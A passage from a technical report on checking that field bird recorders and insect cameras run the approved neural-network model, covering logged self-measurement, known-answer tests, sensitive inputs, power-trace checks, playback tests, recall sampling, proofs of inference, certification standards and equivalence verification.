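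The radio is also the bottleneck for updates. *Secure Update of IoT Devices over Low Data Rate Wireless Networks* (Fitschen, 2021) lists adjusting AI models as one reason to update devices remotely. At 51 bytes per message, DrongoNet-Micro would need 123 messages and nearly six minutes of transmission, which the 1% limit would spread over about ten hours. A complete 256 kB firmware image would take more than two weeks. A team could therefore replace the model by radio, but would probably have to visit the recorder to replace the rest of the firmware.

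### Recorders with no link

Many recorders can't reply to a challenge because they have no connection until someone collects them. Jean and colleagues note that some regions have mobile or LoRaWAN coverage, but that in many others satellites are the only option. ERASMUS addresses this problem by having the device measure itself on a schedule and save the results for later. Each record has the form

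t, H(memory), MAC(t, H(memory))

where t is the time and H is a hash function. The MAC depends on a secret key that only the protected measuring code can use.

Each record needs about 72 bytes, so hourly measurements over 90 days would take up 156 kB, which is negligible on a memory card. The card doesn't need protection because malware that deleted or altered records couldn't create valid replacements, so the laboratory would notice. If the record from 14:00 on 3 May is correct and the one from 15:00 is not, the team knows the firmware changed between those times and can exclude the detections that followed, but it can't recover songs that the altered model discarded.

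The device also needs a clock that software can't reset. Otherwise, malware could delete the record of its presence, set the clock back and leave, and the device would then produce a clean record for the same hour. Malware could also enter and leave the device between two measurements if the schedule were predictable, so Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals that depend on the secret key.

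Measurements can be slow on simple chips. On an 8 MHz processor, measuring 10 kB took 7 seconds, during which the device could do nothing else. A bird recorder should therefore avoid measuring itself at dawn, when most birds sing.

Carpent and colleagues treat a missing record as a sign of tampering. In a forest, it could also mean a flat battery, a corrupted memory card or a cold night. The team would need other evidence, such as a log of the battery voltage, to tell an attack from a breakdown. The team also can't use the history until someone collects it. The collar that Jean and colleagues put on an elephant in Kenya was supposed to release the recorder automatically, but the mechanism failed, and the elephant was still wearing it when they published their paper.

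## Checking the model by its behaviour

Most field recorders lack the protected hardware that attestation needs, but any of them can run a stored input through its network and report the output. If the laboratory already knows what the output should be, this is a known-answer test. On a recorder with DrongoNet-Micro, it could work like this:

1. An engineer picks a set of clips and computes their spectrograms.
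2. The engineer runs the spectrograms through the approved firmware build and records the two output bytes for each one.
3. The engineer copies the spectrograms and the recorded outputs to the recorder's memory card.
4. In the field, the firmware regularly passes each stored spectrogram to the network and compares the new output with the recorded one, byte by byte.
5. The recorder logs the number of mismatches or sends it by radio.

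Unlike a hash of the model file, this test can reveal a faulty kernel, or weights that changed after the firmware copied them to SRAM. It doesn't test the front-end, because the stored inputs are already spectrograms. To test that too, the engineer has to store raw clips, which take up 96,000 bytes each instead of 2,944.

### How many inputs the test needs

Suppose a fault flips the decision on a share d of all clips. A randomly chosen clip fails to reveal the fault with probability 1 − d, and n independent clips all fail to reveal it with probability

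(1 − d)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of detection, this can be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d)

*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses the same relation to plan tests of classifiers on embedded devices. The table applies it to DrongoNet-Micro on an AudioMoth. The 4% row is close to the disagreement rate between Shin's devices with different kernels.

| Flip rate | Inputs needed | Stored as spectrograms | Time for the network | Stored as raw clips | Time with front-end |
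|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 0.22 MB | 16 s | 7.1 MB | 36 s |
| 1% | 299 | 0.88 MB | 63 s | 29 MB | 2.4 min |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8.8 MB | 10.5 min | 288 MB | 24 min |

The times come from Zabidi and colleagues' projections of 210 milliseconds for the network and 273 milliseconds for the spectrogram. They measured the network on a faster chip and scaled the result by clock speed, so the real times may be longer.

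Even the largest set of raw clips takes up less than 1% of a 32 GB memory card, but on a device without a card, 74 spectrograms would nearly fill the AudioMoth's 256 kB of flash. The test can run without interrupting recording. By the same projections, DrongoNet-Micro takes about half a second to process each three-second clip, so the firmware could run one stored spectrogram after each live clip and finish all 2,995 in two and a half hours.

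The formula assumes that the stored clips are a random sample of what the recorder records. A random sample is inefficient if the fault mainly affects one rare species. In the earlier example, compression changed the decision on at least 30 of 100 clips of the rare species. Nine stored clips of that species would have a 96% chance of revealing such a change, whereas nine random clips would probably include none of that species. An engineer can therefore store about ten clips of each important species in addition to the random set.

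Testing a model's behaviour cannot prove that its weights are intact. Le Merrer and Trédan set every weight below 0.003 to zero in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They found no image among the 10,000 in the test set that revealed the change.

### Comparing scores instead of decisions

The formula applies to whatever the test compares, so a test needs fewer inputs if it compares something that changes more often. Scores change more often than decisions because a score can change without crossing the threshold. When Yadav compared two sets of desktop kernels on 300 photographs, the predicted class changed for 6 and the scores differed by more than one step for 65. At those rates, detecting the difference with 95% probability would take 149 inputs if the test compared classes and 13 if it compared scores.

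In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) converted an image classifier's weights from 32 bits to 8. One specially made input revealed the conversion 50% of the time when the model returned only its top class, and 71% of the time when it returned the probabilities of all classes to two decimal places.

Scores can also contain less information than classes. When the model returned only its highest probability, rounded to two decimals, two inputs revealed the conversion 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the class alone, because most of the highest probabilities rounded to 100% both before and after the conversion. The most confident scores of an 8-bit bird detector have the same problem. The firmware can avoid it by comparing the values just before the softmax, as Yadav did.

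An exact comparison works only if the expected outputs come from kernels that round in the same way as the recorder's. Yadav's ESP32-S3, for example, would have failed a test whose expected outputs came from TensorFlow Lite's default desktop kernels. Accepting differences of one or two steps would prevent such false alarms but also hide small faults.

Recording the reference outputs on a spare recorder of the same type, running the same firmware build, is safer. The test then shows whether a recorder in the field has changed since the build was approved, but not whether the build was correct. Yadav's RP2040 board computed some layers incorrectly, and a spare board with the same fault would produce the same wrong outputs. The engineer therefore has to evaluate the build on labelled clips before recording its outputs.

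Integer kernels on a microcontroller normally give the same output every time for the same stored input. In that case, a single mismatch shows that something has changed, without any need for statistics.

### Inputs that react to small changes

The effect of a changed weight depends on the number it multiplies, as the pruning example showed. Some clips therefore reveal a change more clearly than others, and if that number is 0 for a clip, the clip doesn't reveal the change at all.

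He and colleagues search for inputs that make a whole network as reactive as possible, which they call sensitive samples. They measure the reaction by

S = Σᵢ ‖∂yᵢ/∂W‖²

where yᵢ are the network's outputs and W is the set of weights to protect. Each term adds up the squares of the slopes that show how steeply one output changes with each weight. The software starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase S, stopping before the image looks unnatural. It then picks several samples that together activate as many parts of the network as possible, because a part that outputs 0 hides changes in the weights that use its output.

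They tested the method on a traffic-sign classifier that they had altered to misread stop signs. Two sensitive samples revealed the alteration almost every time, while two ordinary images revealed it 10.6% of the time. They calculated S only for the last layer and used floating-point networks. On a microcontroller, the input is also 8-bit, so rounding could remove some of the small adjustments that make a sample sensitive.

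Le Merrer and Trédan instead look for inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the network can change the answer. They altered three digit classifiers in several ways, including quantisation and further training. Fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed class, and testing with 100 such images did not detect quantisation in two of the three classifiers. When they set a network's small weights to zero, up to 79% of the images they had nudged just across a boundary changed class.

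For a bird detector, an engineer can find boundary inputs by choosing clips that score close to the threshold, with no optimisation needed. By the earlier estimate, randomly moving each DrongoNet-Micro score up or down by 0.01 would flip about half the clips within 0.01 of the threshold, which is only 36 of the 5,000 test clips. Testing five clips from that range would give a 97% chance of revealing this fault, while a random selection from the whole test set would need 415 clips for a 95% chance.

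Sensitive samples have that advantage only when the device reports decisions rather than full scores. A shift of 0.01 is more than two steps on the score's 8-bit grid, so firmware that compared full scores would detect it with any clip. Sensitive samples are still useful for detecting changes too small to move the scores of ordinary clips.

### Firmware that recognises the test

A known-answer test is good at detecting accidental changes but poor at detecting deliberate tampering. The test inputs are stored in a file on the card, so altered firmware can detect when it is processing one. It could then run a stored copy of the original network just for the test, as it could with a hash check, or copy the recorded answers from the card.

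Sending new inputs by radio would prevent the firmware from storing the answers in advance, but it is slow. One spectrogram needs 58 messages of 51 bytes, so a link that carries 300 messages a day could deliver five spectrograms. The firmware could also identify any input that arrived by radio as a test.

In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) show that inputs more sensitive than ordinary ones to changes in a model are also statistically easier to recognise, so an operator can pick them out even when they arrive mixed with ordinary inputs. They tested five kinds of specially made images against a dishonest operator who knew the method and used the original model to answer suspected tests. The best kind then needed 2,589 images for a 95% chance of finding ten changed answers, while ordinary images needed 221.

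### Checking a model by its power use

A processor's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes, so a changed weight can alter the current the chip draws. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) uses this effect to check a network without reading its weights or outputs. Paul and Zuzak used an STM32F303RC chip, which has an Arm Cortex-M4 core like those in the AudioMoth and the TinyChirp board.

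They put a 10-ohm resistor in the chip's supply line and measured the voltage across it 96 million times a second. While the model was known to be intact, they recorded 500 power traces of the network processing the same input. A filter kept only the part of each trace near 225 kHz, where the chip's computation showed most clearly. They used one filtered trace as the template and calculated its correlation with each of the other 499.

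To check the model later, they record five more inferences on the same input and correlate the recordings with the template. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, gives the probability that correlations this different from the original 499 would arise by chance. If that probability is below a chosen limit, the method reports a change.

They ran four networks, for recognising spoken keywords, people in images, everyday objects and handwritten digits. They made 100 altered copies of each in each of three ways:

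- retraining the whole network to respond to a hidden trigger
- retraining only the last layer with wrong labels
- changing four weights in the last layer

The 1,600 test cases consisted of 1,200 altered copies and 400 tests of unaltered networks, 100 for each network. Five inferences were enough to detect every altered copy, with no false alarms on the unaltered networks. In a separate experiment on the digit network, the method also detected a change to a single bit.

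With no false alarms in 400 tests, the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.75%, but it could still be close to that. At a rate of 0.75%, a team that checked 40 recorders every day would get a false alarm about every three days.

With three inferences instead of five, the method wrongly reported changes in 26% to 77% of tests on unaltered networks, which is also hard to explain. Paul and Zuzak note that the test needs at least five measurements to be valid. But in this kind of test, the chosen limit should control the false-alarm rate, and a smaller sample should mainly cause missed changes. The traces may therefore vary in ways that the statistical model doesn't capture.

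Field conditions would add more variation. Paul and Zuzak mention temperature as a source of natural differences and acknowledge that environmental changes could trigger the method, but they report no tests at different temperatures or supply voltages. A constant rise in current doesn't affect the correlation, so a warmer chip that only drew more power would cause no problem, but a change in clock speed could. If the clock ran 1% fast and the 225 kHz signal sped up with it, the signal would move to the edge of the filter and, after one millisecond, be more than two cycles ahead of the template.

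A drop in battery voltage may also change the trace, unless the resistor sits after a regulator that keeps the chip's voltage constant. A 10-ohm resistor would lower the supply voltage by 0.4 volts at the 40 milliamps that an AudioMoth can draw while writing to its card, so the recorder would need a switch to bypass the resistor except during checks.

The measuring equipment is a larger obstacle. At 96 million samples a second, the AudioMoth's working memory would fill in about 1.5 milliseconds. The recorder would need a second, faster device to take the measurements, and the laboratory would have to trust that device as well. Each recorder also needs its own 500 reference traces, and a new set after every model update. For 40 recorders, that means 20,000 traces recorded under controlled conditions.

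Michscan also uses a fixed test input, so it has the same weakness as a known-answer test. Firmware that recognised the input could run a copy of the original network and produce the expected power trace. Paul and Zuzak assume that such small devices can't hold several applications at once, but a 6.26 kB bird detector leaves plenty of room for a second one. For ecological sensors, the method is better suited to a workbench, where a team could check its recorders between field seasons at a steady temperature and voltage.

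### Playing known calls to the microphone

Stored inputs bypass the microphone, amplifier and weatherproof cover. A biologist can include these parts in the test by playing known calls from a loudspeaker near the recorder and checking which ones it saves. Altered firmware can't easily distinguish these calls from those of a live bird. If someone had installed a model that ignores a protected species, playing that species' song would reveal it.

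The biologist has to count detections rather than compare outputs byte for byte, because wind and background noise differ each time. Suppose a working recorder saves 98.3% of the played calls. Out of 20 calls, it would miss two or more only 4.5% of the time. If water in the microphone meant it saved only 80%, it would miss two or more 93% of the time. Twenty calls are therefore enough to reveal serious damage, but far too few to distinguish 98% from 97%.

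The distance between the loudspeaker and the microphone has to be the same at each visit. In open air, doubling it cuts the power that reaches the microphone to a quarter, which reduces the recorded signal as much as halving the amplifier's gain. A small loudspeaker may also reproduce high notes poorly and make a good microphone look faulty. The best comparison is therefore between calls played on the day of installation and the same calls played later, with the same loudspeaker in the same place.

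Live birds may answer the recording, so the biologist should note when she played each call and count only the clips saved at those times. A small buzzer inside the case could run a simpler test every day without a visit. This test would reveal a dead microphone, but not a leaf covering the opening if the sound reached the microphone from inside.

An insect camera can be checked in a similar way with a printed picture of an insect. The model's score would vary a little between photographs of the same picture, as it did when Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice, so a single missed detection would be weak evidence that the model had changed.

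### Keeping a share of the discarded clips

If a recorder saves only its detections, a biologist can listen to them to measure precision, but not recall, because the clips it missed weren't saved. Suppose it saves 2,304 clips with birds in one day. These could be 98.3% of 2,344 clips with birds, or 80% of 2,880, and the biologist couldn't tell which from the saved clips.

The firmware can solve this by keeping a random share of the clips it would otherwise discard. In the earlier example, where 10% of the day's 28,800 clips contain birds, DrongoNet-Micro discards about 21,400 a day. Keeping 1% of them would add 214 clips to the roughly 7,400 it already saves, and a 32 GB card would last about 44 days instead of 45.

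If the biologist finds m birds among the retained clips, the recorder has missed about m/f in total, where f is the share it kept. Its recall is then approximately

D / (D + m/f)

where D is the number of saved detections that really contain birds. After 45 days, a recorder with 98.3% recall would have saved about 127,400 clips with birds, and the 9,600 or so retained clips would contain about 22 more. The formula gives 127,400 / (127,400 + 2,200), or 98.3%. Chance variation in the 22 makes the estimate uncertain by less than one percentage point either way. If recall had fallen to 80%, the retained clips would contain about 260 birds, which would be hard to overlook.

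Listening to 9,600 clips takes eight hours, although a larger model could first pick out the clips likely to contain birds. The method works less well for rare species. If the recorder misses ten songs of one species, a 1% sample has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

The laboratory can also check retained clips without listening to them, by running them through the approved firmware build to see whether it would have discarded them too. This works like a known-answer test, but with sound from the actual site. If the recorder and the approved build disagree on 1% of discarded clips, a day and a half of retained clips would reveal this with 95% probability. If the recorder also stores each clip's score, the laboratory can compare the scores exactly.

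The firmware has to choose the clips at random, regardless of their scores. It should also include clips rejected by any earlier filter, such as the one in TinyChirp that removes quiet clips before the network runs. Altered firmware could still keep only harmless clips, so a team could hang a second, ordinary recorder nearby that saves everything for an hour a day, or about 115 MB a day.

Recorders that send only short messages need a more compact check. *TinyMLOps* points out that a company can easily monitor a model's inputs on its own servers, but not on a device that keeps its data. It suggests recording simple statistics on the device and sharing those. A bird recorder could count how many clips received each of the 256 possible scores, which would take 512 bytes a day. A sudden shift in all scores would suggest a fault in the gain, front-end or model, while a gradual shift might only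 mean that the birds had stopped singing for the season.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output, and it doesn't require trusting the computer that ran the model. The prover first publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The prover then expresses the network's arithmetic as a set of equations and generates a proof that they all hold. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

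Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), and most of the computation goes into generating it. Proving times have fallen quickly. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that one system needed 88.3 seconds to prove one result from VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters, and that a later system needed 2.2 seconds. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to generate the proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

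The computers used to produce these proofs have far more memory than a field sensor. *Bionetta* (2025) tested proof systems on several networks, including LeNet-5, the small digit classifier that Busoye and colleagues fitted into 2 kB of memory. The test machine had 350 GB of memory, over a million times as much as an AudioMoth. *zkComposer* (2026), which describes a method for speeding up proofs, also measures their memory use in gigabytes. DrongoNet-Micro has about 16,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, so proving its results should take much less memory than proving VGG-16's, but it would still take far more than running the network.

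The proofs are also large for a slow radio link. The 88-second system produced a 341 kB proof, which would take about three weeks to send at 300 messages a day of 51 bytes each.

A laboratory could generate proofs itself for clips that it collects from the card. It could then show a regulator, without revealing the model, that the approved model gives a particular score for a clip. If the model is public, as DrongoNet is, the regulator can run it on the clip instead. Neither method would show that the clip came from the forest.

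### Lessons from hosted language models

People who use a language model over the internet have a similar problem, because they can't see which model on the company's servers produces the reply. The company might have replaced the model with a smaller or more heavily quantised one to save money.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test of whether replies from a service and replies from a trusted copy of the model could come from the same distribution. The test needs many replies because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

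Such tests can miss quantisation, the kind of change that matters most on a microcontroller. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the test to quantised versions of smaller language models. The test detected them less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. Running the right model with different software could also cause a false alarm. To avoid this, *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrates its test on several legitimate ways of running the same model.

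Comparing probabilities works much better than comparing text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the model a single letter, average the probabilities of the most likely next words or word fragments, and compare these averages with earlier ones. Their method could detect a single step of further training. At the prices they used, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for a test that compares replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the probabilities. It uses inputs for which the model's two most likely answers are nearly tied, which are the equivalent of bird clips that score close to the threshold.

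Testers of hosted models need statistics even when they can see the probabilities, because the same request can give slightly different probabilities each time. The request may run on a different processor or together with other people's requests. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate a changed model from changed software or hardware, since either can affect users.

A playback test of a bird recorder needs these statistics, unlike a test with stored inputs, because its scores vary every time. The permutation test that Chauvin and colleagues use would suit it well. A biologist could play 50 calls at installation and again three months later, and calculate the difference between the two average scores. A computer would then shuffle the 100 scores into two random groups of 50 thousands of times and count how often the groups' averages differed by at least as much. If only 1% of the shuffles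 did, the recorder, the loudspeaker or the site has probably changed.

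## What an evaluation record must name

A laboratory can check a recorder's hash or test outputs only against values that the evaluators wrote down when they tested the model. An evaluation record contains those values and states what was tested, on which data, by what procedure and with what result. Papers on bird and insect detectors contain parts of such a record, but they are not required to contain all of it.

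### What "certified" can mean

Certification normally means that an independent body has checked a product against a written requirement and identified the version it checked. No such scheme appears to exist for ordinary monitoring recorders and insect cameras. If a manufacturer calls its bird detector certified, buyers have to ask who tested it, which firmware build they tested, and against what requirement.

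Regulators take more interest when a detection triggers an action. Germany's Federal Nature Conservation Act, as amended in 2022, accepts camera or radar systems that slow a wind turbine when a protected bird approaches. The Act describes what the system must do, detect the bird early enough to slow the rotor to idling speed, but doesn't specify a software version. An update that made the detector miss distant birds would therefore weaken the protection without breaching this description, unless the permit required a new test.

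In Australia, the Felixer device uses sensors to recognise feral cats and sprays them with poison gel. Because it uses poison, the national regulator of pesticides and veterinary medicines oversees it. But approving a poison doesn't settle which version of the recognition software may release it.

### How measuring instruments identify their software

Authorities that approve fuel pumps, electricity meters and shop scales have long faced the same verification problem that remote recorders pose. They test one example of an instrument, the factory makes thousands more, and years later an inspector has to find out whether a given instrument still runs the approved software.

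The European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive requires instruments to identify their software readily and to keep evidence of any intervention. Two guides, WELMEC 7.2 from the association of European metrology authorities and OIML D 31 from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, specify that the identifier must be inseparable from the software and that the instrument must display it on command or during operation. A version number in an editable settings file would not meet this requirement, because someone could replace the program and leave the number unchanged.

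The guides also distinguish two kinds of settings. Type-specific parameters have the same value in every instrument of a type, so they count as part of the approved software. Device-specific parameters, such as a calibration factor, differ between instruments, and the manufacturer has to secure them separately. This distinction would suit a bird recorder, where DrongoNet-Micro's threshold of 0.35 would be type-specific and a correction for one recorder's microphone would be device-specific.

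D 31 allows two kinds of software update, verified and traced. After a verified update, someone has to inspect the instrument before it returns to use. In a traced update, the instrument checks that the new software is genuine and intact, and logs the installation. A recorder that accepts signed updates and keeps a log would come close to supporting traced updates.

An inspector can check a scale with a one-kilogram weight, but no single sound can show whether a bird detector still works. The evaluation therefore has to supply evidence of how well the approved version performs, because software identification shows only that this version is present.

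### From a trained model to an aircraft

Aviation engineers are trying to ensure that a neural network's test results still hold on the computer that will run it in flight. An American and a European body are jointly drafting a standard for this, called ARP6983 or ED-324. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) identify semantics preservation as the standard's main objective for implementation. They take this to mean that the embedded computer should reproduce exactly what the model does in the training software.

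*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for meeting the standard, which was then still an unpublished draft. The method uses a chain of three models. The first is the trained model in its training software. Engineers export it to a model description, a file that defines every operation independently of that software. They then use the description to build the target model, which includes the processor, the compiler and their settings. The draft standard covers only networks that finish training before installation, and only functions whose failure would fall into the less serious categories.

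The description matters because the same word can mean different things in different training programs. Gauffriau and colleagues compare max-pooling layers in two common training programs, Keras and PyTorch. With the "same" setting, Keras adds padding only at the right and bottom edges of an image, while PyTorch adds it equally on opposite sides. Suppose a layer pools the row 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 in pairs. Keras pads the end and returns 5, 4, 3. PyTorch, with a padding of one, pads both ends and returns 1, 5, 4. Both outputs have three numbers, so a faulty conversion would cause no error message.

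Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail for a description, each including the previous one. The examples on the right apply them to a bird detector.

| Level | What the description fixes | Bird detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The formula of each layer | A convolution followed by ReLU |
| 1 | Number formats, and the treatment of results that are out of range | 8-bit activations, clipped at −128 and 127 |
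| 2 | The order of operations, and approximations of functions such as exponentials | How the front-end sums and takes logarithms |
| 3 | The use of the hardware, including rounding and the compiler's choices | Whether requantisation rounds once or twice |

Only level 3 allows the target model to match the trained model bit for bit. ONNX, a widely used format for exchanging models, doesn't fully reach level 1 because it leaves some out-of-range results undefined. An ONNX or TensorFlow Lite file is therefore only part of the description an evaluation record needs.

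Integer arithmetic removes much of the work at level 2. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (Geyer, Freitag and colleagues, 2024) recommends fixed-point numbers (integers with an agreed number of binary places) for aircraft because the order of additions then doesn't affect the result. It also reports that rounding once after adding up all the products is more accurate than rounding each product. In a bird detector, the order still matters wherever the front-end uses floating point.

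### A tolerance instead of an exact match

Matching a floating-point training program bit for bit is expensive, and no 8-bit conversion can do it. Valot and colleagues therefore propose a tolerance. Let M₁ be the trained model's error on a labelled test set, M₂ the target model's error on the same set, and R the largest acceptable error. The engineers look for a tolerance ε and a safety margin g such that

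M₁ ≤ R − g and |difference in outputs| ≤ ε together guarantee M₂ ≤ R

For the mean absolute error, g equals ε, because the average error can't grow by more than the largest change in any output. One of their networks, which estimates a helicopter's weight, had a mean absolute error of 0.053 and a limit of 0.07, which leaves a tolerance of 0.017. The share of the variation that the network explains allowed a tolerance of only 0.008, so that became the tolerance for the whole network.

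In this method, data scientists evaluate the trained model on labelled data and set the tolerance. Implementation engineers then compare outputs, which they can do without having the labels or knowing how the data scientists measure accuracy.

The weight estimator's 32-bit floating-point outputs on an embedded processor differed from the trained model's by at most 0.0000007. A 14-bit integer version differed by 0.002 and passed, while a 12-bit version differed by 0.02 and failed. The integer versions ran only in modified software on a server, and the tests went no lower than 10 bits, so they don't show how an 8-bit network would perform on a small chip. Two versions of a second network puzzlingly failed a tolerance of 0.015, although their listed difference was 0.01.

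These differences are the largest among 4,288 test inputs, and other inputs could produce larger ones. If no difference in the sample exceeds the tolerance, the share of similar inputs that would exceed it is below about 0.07% with 95% confidence. Valot and colleagues suggest including a limit on the probability of exceeding the tolerance in the model description, along with ε.

For classifiers, they shift the scores by ε in the most harmful direction, count the correct answers again, and repeat this for several values of ε. Lowering every score by ε is equivalent to raising the threshold by ε, so the published figures for DrongoNet-Micro are enough for a rough calculation. Zabidi and colleagues required a recall of 98%. Recall averaged 98.30% at a threshold of 0.35 and 97.1% at 0.40, so it would fall to 98% if scores dropped by about

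0.05 × (98.30 − 98.00) / (98.30 − 97.1) = 0.0125

That is three steps on the 8-bit score grid, but the tolerance depends on which training run's model a team installs. The best of the five runs had a recall of 98.64%, which would allow six steps at the same rate of decline. The worst had a recall of 97.88%, which was below the requirement even before any change.

Upward shifts fill the memory card sooner, so they need a limit of their own.

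### What five published detectors report

The table compares the basis of each published result with what the researchers ran on hardware.

| Detector | Basis of the published accuracy | What ran on hardware | What the hardware tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyChirp | Held-out three-second clips | 8-bit network on an nRF52840 board | Time, memory and energy |
| WrenNet | Test clips of 70 species | Converted network in custom AudioMoth firmware | Time and energy |
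| PolyChirp | 8-bit networks on held-out clips | 8-bit networks under several runtimes on two boards | Time, energy and flash |
| DrongoNet-Micro | AUC in floating point, recall and precision in 8 bits | 8-bit network on a Portenta H7 | Time, memory and power |
| Insect camera | Stored test images and field datasets | Network on an ESP32-S3 with fast kernels | Speed and power |

None of the measurements in the last column would reveal that a device is computing incorrect scores if it runs at the expected speed. Huang and colleagues list accuracy, precision and recall for TinyChirp under the heading "On-device Prediction Performance", but the heading doesn't establish whether the board or a desktop computer produced the scores.

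Running the complete test on the device would be practical. DrongoNet's 5,000 test clips take up 480 MB as raw audio. Based on projected processing times for an AudioMoth, one recorder could process them all in about 40 minutes, including computing the spectrograms. This would test the firmware build that goes into the forest, but not the recorder's microphone or case.

DrongoNet-Micro's floating-point AUC of 0.981 can't be tied to a single model file, because it is an average over five training runs. It also appears in a table with "TFLite INT8-quantised" in the caption. Zabidi and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold of 0.35 using recall on the same test clips for which they report recall. The resulting bias is probably small because they chose only one number, but a record should name the clips used to choose the threshold. Duboisset and colleagues chose PolyChirp's thresholds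 on training and validation clips and kept the test clips separate.

In PolyChirp, one 8-bit network can become several firmware builds. Microflow translates the model file into program code before installation, IREE can also compile it, and the board's accelerator needs a third, closed-source tool. After such a translation, the recorder may no longer hold the original file, in which case it can't hash it. The evaluation record then needs the hash of the original file, the hash of the finished firmware, and the version of the tool that converted one into the other.

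The front-end can also differ between these builds. The accelerator can compute the Fourier transform for PolyChirp's smaller spectrogram, but boards without an accelerator use the main processor. Duboisset and colleagues nevertheless report only one set of accuracy figures for each 8-bit network.

TinyChirp's record would need to name the resampling method. Huang and colleagues reduced their recordings from 48,000 to 16,000 samples per second with a zero-order hold, which, in its simplest form, keeps every third sample. This creates false frequencies, which would also have been in the training clips. An engineer who installed a better resampler on the recorder would remove these false frequencies, but would also give the network input that differs from the clips it was trained on.

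### Whether equivalence can be proved

A comparison on 5,000 clips leaves every other sound untested. Some computer scientists try instead to prove that two networks agree on every input in a given set. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, use two definitions. Two networks with outputs r(x) and t(x) are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if

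‖r(x) − t(x)‖ < ε for every x in the set

They are top-1 equivalent if, for every x in the set, both give the highest score to the same class.

Neither definition directly fits a detector with a threshold of 0.35. Scores of 0.355 and 0.346 differ by less than 0.01, but the sensor saves the clip only for the first. Scores of 0.40 and 0.30 satisfy top-1 equivalence because both make "no bird" the more probable class, but they also lead to opposite decisions. Adding 0.619 to the softmax's "bird" input in both networks solves the second problem. Before the adjustment, the "bird" score is at least 0.35 exactly when the "bird" input is no more than 0.619 below the "no bird" input, since ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.619. After it, top-1 equivalence means that the two networks make the same decision, except for exact ties.

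The choice of inputs matters even more. A trained model and its 8-bit version will almost certainly disagree on some possible spectrogram, one that scores just above the threshold before rounding and just below it afterwards. Researchers therefore usually prove equivalence only for small regions around known inputs.

Even this can take very long. Each ReLU has two possible states, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of behaviour. Within one pattern the network is linear and easy to analyse, but a proof may have to cover a huge number of them. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. This means that one input on which the networks differ disproves equivalence and is quick to check, but every known method of confirming equivalence takes exponentially long on some networks.

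Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, found that exact integer arithmetic can make verification harder still. They proved that deciding whether a quantised network's outputs always satisfy a given condition is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and researchers believe it contains problems harder than any in coNP.

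That result is less discouraging for bird detectors than it sounds, because the proof uses numbers whose bit length grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Henzinger and colleagues also point out that their conditions can express more than engineers usually need. When the length is fixed at 8 bits, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, which puts the problem back in coNP. Both theorems describe how difficulty grows across all networks, so they don't determine how hard one particular network is to verify.

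The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. DrongoNet-Micro has only 919 parameters, but its first layer alone has roughly 15,000 to 18,000 ReLUs, depending on the padding, because each of its six filters has a separate ReLU at every position in the 184-by-16 spectrogram. The network that Henzinger and colleagues tested has 52,650 parameters but only 96 ReLUs in its hidden layers.

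They checked whether small changes to the pixels could alter the answer of that network, which classifies handwritten digits with 6-bit arithmetic. Their method settled all 99 cases for the smallest changes and 56% of cases for changes four times as large. Teuber and colleagues' tool took 13 to 707 seconds to prove equivalence on regions they had chosen to be difficult, but for pairs of networks with only 5 or 64 inputs, compared with 2,944 for DrongoNet-Micro.

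The same tool was much better at finding disagreements. It found a disagreement in 890 of 900 regions known to contain one, taking an average of 2.7 seconds for each. A bird laboratory could use such a tool to search for clips on which the trained model and the 8-bit one disagree, even if the tool never completes a proof.

A proof also has to describe the arithmetic on the device. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) alternates between choosing the number of bits for each layer and checking whether the quantized network still gives the same top class as the original near selected inputs, using each counterexample to guide the next choice. But it rounds only the weights and biases, so its proofs don't cover a microcontroller that also rounds activations.

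Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, come closer, because they express the sums, rounding and clipping of common 8-bit software as exact constraints. Their constraint for requantisation rounds once, so it would turn the earlier example's total of 3,893 into 36, whereas a kernel that rounds twice gives 37. A proof based on the wrong rounding rule would still be valid, but for a different program from the one the recorder runs.

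An engineer can avoid the search through patterns by calculating a mathematical error bound, which is the most that all the rounding could change the output. Geyer and colleagues found these bounds usable for networks with a few layers, but too large to be useful for an 18-layer image classifier. A bird detector with three or four layers is a better candidate, though its bound could still exceed a tolerance of three steps.

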